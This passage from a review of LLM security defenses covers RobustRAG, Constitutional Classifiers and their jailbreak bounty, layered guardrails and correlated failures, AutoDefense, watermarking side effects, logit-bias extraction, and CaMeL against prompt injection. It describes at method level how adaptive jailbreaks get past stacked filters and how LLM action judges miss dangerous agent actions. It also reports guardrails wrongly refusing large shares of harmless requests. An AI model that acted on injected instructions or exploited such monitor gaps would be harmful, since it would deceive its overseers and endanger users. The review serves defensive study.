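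Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then answers again from these keywords, without the passages. In the short-answer tests, if all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of them, so a single bad passage could not add a new keyword. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the ten separate runs.

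Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several datasets, with one bad passage among ten. On short-answer questions about current events, the keyword version with the Mistral model answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. They could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the bad passage contained for 38% of these questions, and for 71% of the questions in the multiple-choice version.

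These percentages are guaranteed minimums, and results against actual attacks were better. Under a prompt injection attack on the short-answer questions, ordinary RAG answered 5% correctly and the keyword version 72%. The defense made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. It depends on good passages outnumbering bad ones, and the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad.

For the bank, the method suits questions whose answers appear in several independent documents, such as the rules on foreign transaction fees. It cannot help with a customer's receipt, because there is only one receipt and no other documents to outweigh it. Questions that require combining facts from several passages are also difficult, and Xiang and colleagues leave them to future work.

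### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested guardrails against hundreds of human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example prompts and answers for each kind, and the researchers made more by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

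Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of them reported a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for it to be usable as a product.

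The evidence that the method is practical comes from a later version, built to block information on chemical weapons. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. The human attackers had not tried to break this version, so the paper does not show that any single system is both practical and able to withstand human attacks.

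In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks on the older design that disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt, a weakness Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. The new "exchange" classifier therefore reads the answer together with the prompt. Disguising answers also makes the model perform worse. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that better attacks could reduce this loss.

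Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter check before it. In the final system this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the model computes anyway. By their estimate, a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In training they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and both then contributed to the decision.

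The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
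| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but those figures come from different classifiers and different traffic. In their own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems had even lower rates.

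The gain in security is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities instead of one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

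The bank could not build the final system itself, because a probe needs the model's activations and only someone who runs the model has those.

### Guardrails for a particular field

A filter for weapons information will not detect an assistant giving unsuitable investment advice. Verma and colleagues advise firms to add such risks to the general lists of risks, and some of them helped test how much this matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann and colleagues drew up risk categories for investment management and capital markets. They argue that developers who ignore the setting where a system is used may focus on less relevant harms and miss the ones that matter there, leaving a "safety gap".

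Researchers ran general-purpose guardrails on financial content that red teams had collected, and the guardrails missed most of the risks in the researchers' categories. This supports the survey's advice more directly than anything in the survey itself, although a guardrail can be expected to miss a category it wasn't trained to recognize. A bank can't treat a good score on a general safety test as evidence that a guardrail will catch the risks specific to its business.

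The constitutional method could help fill the gap, since changing the rules and generating new examples is easier than collecting thousands of real violations. A bank could write rules that separate explaining how a bond works from recommending that a customer buy one. That boundary may be harder to draw than the one around weapons. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic, and most questions from a bank's customers are close to the subjects its guardrail would have to cover.

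## Combining layers and limiting what the system can do

Verma and colleagues mainly recommend combining defenses, for example stacking several guardrails or using filters together with safety training. They compare this to the Swiss cheese model, which safety engineers use in aviation and chemical plants. In that model, each layer of protection is like a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the basic argument for layers in AI, which is that no single technique guarantees enough safety.

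Verma and colleagues expect combining defenses to work because different defenses' mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated". They cite no measurements for this, although the value of each extra layer depends on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps.

### What a second layer is worth

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the share that gets past both is:

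$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here p is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the filters always miss the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of attacks that both filters miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second filter still stops almost half of what the first one misses, but a firm that assumed independence would expect it to stop nine tenths.

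False alarms add up too, as they do in erase-and-check. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the total would stay at 2%. Filters with independent errors therefore protect better against attackers but also block more harmless requests.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation between the errors of systems that check an agent's actions before they run. Two LLM judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of 560 proposed actions that a check should block. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help.

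Combining a judge with a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. These extra rules didn't improve any stack that already had three judges, because the judges had caught those cases. A layer's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack.

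These results support the survey's premise only for some combinations. Yang found no sign of correlation between rules and judges but could not establish that they are independent, and nobody in the experiment adapted attacks to the checks. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which the original rules did not target. For the bank's assistant, adding an ordinary software check on refunds to an LLM judge would probably help more than adding a second LLM judge.

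### Stacks under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) cite the survey's premise and test it against jailbreaks. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and ran adaptive attacks on each separately and then on the whole stack. The strongest safeguard, a guard model like Llama Guard, let 3% of attacks through. All seven together let 2% through, but the difference is too small to measure reliably.

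They therefore tested the other six without the guard model. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, and all six together let through 57%. Multiplying their separate rates would have predicted about 14%. That prediction fails because five of the six barely changed the attack's success, so their rates mostly reflect how often the attack succeeds against the model they all share. A more careful estimate, which counted only the requests that got past every layer when each was tested alone, gave 47%, which was still too low.

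Some harmful requests are also easier to get answered than others. If the model readily answers a request, an attacker has a good chance of success whichever safeguard surrounds the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that these differences between requests account for 71% of the correlation between failures of the six weaker layers. They could not attribute the rest to particular pairs of mechanisms, since no pair failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

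The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. The 83 included 23 that every layer had allowed when tested alone. Two of the layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the layers do not work independently. Vicuna is an old model and the test questions are difficult, so a modern product should do better. But on Llama 2, the six-layer stack also let through 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3%.

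Layers are less likely to fail independently against an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs that all of them miss. Even when errors are independent, repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing both filters, 100 unrelated attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a pipeline that had stopped every earlier attack on the same requests.

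Even the strong guard model's performance depended on the kind of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a second attack method with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the share of attacks the model let through rose from 3% to 19%. A second layer that works differently is still worth having, but multiplying miss rates from separate tests gives at most a best-case estimate of how well the layers work together.

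### Several models as one defense

The survey extends layering to defenses in which several LLMs cooperate. Its main example is *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The system reads the protected model's answer but not the user's prompt, so the wording of a jailbreak cannot influence it directly. One model infers the intention behind the answer, another infers what the user probably asked, without the jailbreak wording, and a third decides whether the answer is acceptable. A coordinator passes messages among them, and the system replaces a rejected answer with a refusal.

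In tests on GPT-3.5, AutoDefense reduced the success rate of one jailbreak method from 55.74% to 7.95%. A single model that did the whole analysis reduced it to 9.44%, so most of the benefit came from checking the answer carefully. Dividing the work among three roles lowered the rate by only about 1.5 more percentage points. All three roles ran on the same model, Llama 2, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

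Adding a different kind of model helped more with false alarms. When the agents used a smaller version of Llama 2, they wrongly rejected 37.32% of harmless answers. Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent cut this to 6.80%, and the defense against attacks remained competitive. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) calls for testing such systems on newer models and a wider range of jailbreaks.

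### When one protection weakens another

Protections can also interfere with each other. Two of the survey's authors found an example in watermarking, which adds a statistical signal to a model's text so that software can recognize it as machine-made. One common method uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones and would be very unlikely to contain 90 by chance.

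In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested this method and Gumbel watermarking on seven models. Safety training adjusts the probabilities of words, and watermarking then disturbs the choice of words. The effect differed between models. With the Gumbel watermark, Qwen2-7B gave 3.9% more unsafe answers and 9.1% fewer wrongful refusals. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused far more harmless questions.

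Their remedy is to generate several watermarked answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. Two to four answers were enough to restore most of the lost truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without making the watermark harder to detect. Each additional answer brings a smaller gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42.

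The remedy takes more computation, about four times as much for four answers as for one. The Gumbel method normally gives the same answer each time for a given key and prompt, so the researchers had to add randomness and give up its guarantee of leaving the model's word probabilities unchanged. Any problem the reward model fails to detect can also remain in the chosen answer.

### Restricting the API

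Some defenses remove features that attackers could use. For example, an API may report the probabilities of possible next tokens and offer a setting called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both features are useful to developers, but they can also help someone copy part of a model or recover a hidden prompt.

A provider can withhold the probabilities, but customers who can set logit bias may still be able to work them out with enough queries. With an older method, the number of queries grows with the size of the vocabulary. Verma and colleagues describe a later result by Finlayson and colleagues in which the number grows instead with the hidden dimension, the number of values the model uses internally to represent each token. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, that would mean about 31 times fewer queries,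 other things being equal. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers can rely less on the attack being slow.

Removing logit bias is a stronger defense, since Verma and colleagues know of no way to recover the full probabilities without it. They report that most providers no longer offer the setting. Customers who used it for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a model to choose between two labels, lose that option. Developers might eventually design models without the mathematical property that makes the faster method work.

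The survey gives another example from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network. When a provider processes several requests as a batch, one customer's request can affect another's answer. The provider, but not the customers, can shuffle the requests, use larger buffers and add some randomness to the assignment of tokens.

### Limiting what injected instructions can do

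Tool isolation works on the assumption that some hostile instructions will get past the filters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so its designs restrict the tasks an agent can perform.

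In the bank's case, a model could read a receipt and pass only the date and amount, in a fixed format, to the refund software. A payment order hidden in the receipt then couldn't reach a tool. But the assistant also couldn't carry out a customer's request to "pay whatever this letter asks for", because the restriction prevents the letter's contents from determining the action.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, is designed to keep more of this flexibility. It builds on a pattern in which one model plans the work from the user's request, while a second model with no tools reads the untrusted material. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels data by source and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

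CaMeL is more precise than an ordinary sandbox, which limits what a program can access. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL could allow the assistant to email an account balance to the account's owner but block the same message to an address found in a receipt. Someone has to write the policies that set these limits, though, and a mistake in them could let an attack through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to guarantee how information flows through a plan, and suggests a simpler language designed for security.

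*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or marking and repeating instructions in the prompt. It calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". The stricter design patterns give up more flexibility, but a developer can check their restrictions more easily. Neither approach guarantees a correct answer. A hostile receipt could still make the model reading it report the wrong amount, so the bank would need the eligibility check in its refund software.

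Current industry guidance also pays attention to what agents can do. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes security advice, released a new list of the ten most critical risks for LLM applications in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
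4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Most of these correspond to an entry point or an attacker's goal in the survey. Excessive agency differs because the developer creates the risk by giving a system more power than it needs. The risks are not ranked by number of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time even though recorded incidents are relatively few. In September, OWASP announced an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

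### Testing the whole application

Because layers interact, a firm has to test the whole application as well as its parts. Verma and colleagues recommend this for systems with several agents or tools, where an attacker may be able to chain weaknesses in different components. They also identify several ways testing can give misleading results.

A developer may block a successful attack with a filter or more training, but the fix may cover only the exact prompts the testers found. The same attack can also work again on a later version of the model. An old prompt may stop working for unrelated reasons, so passing earlier tests doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

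Replacing the model that judges actions can change a defense considerably. In Yang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged only 4. A firm that upgraded its judge without adjusting anything else would have had fewer complaints, even though its defense had become much weaker. Also, 50 of 112 batches meant for one Claude Opus version went to another, so firms that rent a judge should record which model answered.

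The scoring can be wrong too. Red teams often use an LLM to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Verma and colleagues warn that these judges have blind spots and can be manipulated by attackers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same judge the same text twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. In a sample of 618 answers, a human reviewer counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated judges counted 402. The sample contained mostly difficult cases, so the usual error is probably smaller.

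Results also depend on how testers count a request for human review. One judge in Yang's study, GPT-5.5, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referring an action to a person counted as catching it, but 9.8% if nobody was available to review those actions. A bank that relies on employee approval therefore needs to test whether its employees catch bad refunds.

Safety scores can rise just because models become more capable. Verma and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who showed that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. For instance, a model that knows more will usually do better on a test of truthful answers without being any harder to attack. Verma and colleagues advise testers to report this correlation and to develop tests that separate safety from general ability.

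Verma and colleagues end by recommending that red teams combine human and automated attacks, because automated ones tend to resemble each other. For harms that affect particular groups, they recommend evaluators from matching backgrounds and a process for settling disagreements. They also call for tests that span several turns of conversation and tests of answers that may be harmless in one setting but harmful in another.

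Verma and colleagues recommend keeping records of attacks, their variations and the fixes, much as security teams track software vulnerabilities. The records should include whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. The bank could turn each successful attack into a permanent test and rerun all the tests, along with a set of harmless requests, whenever it or its provider changes the model, a filter or a tool.
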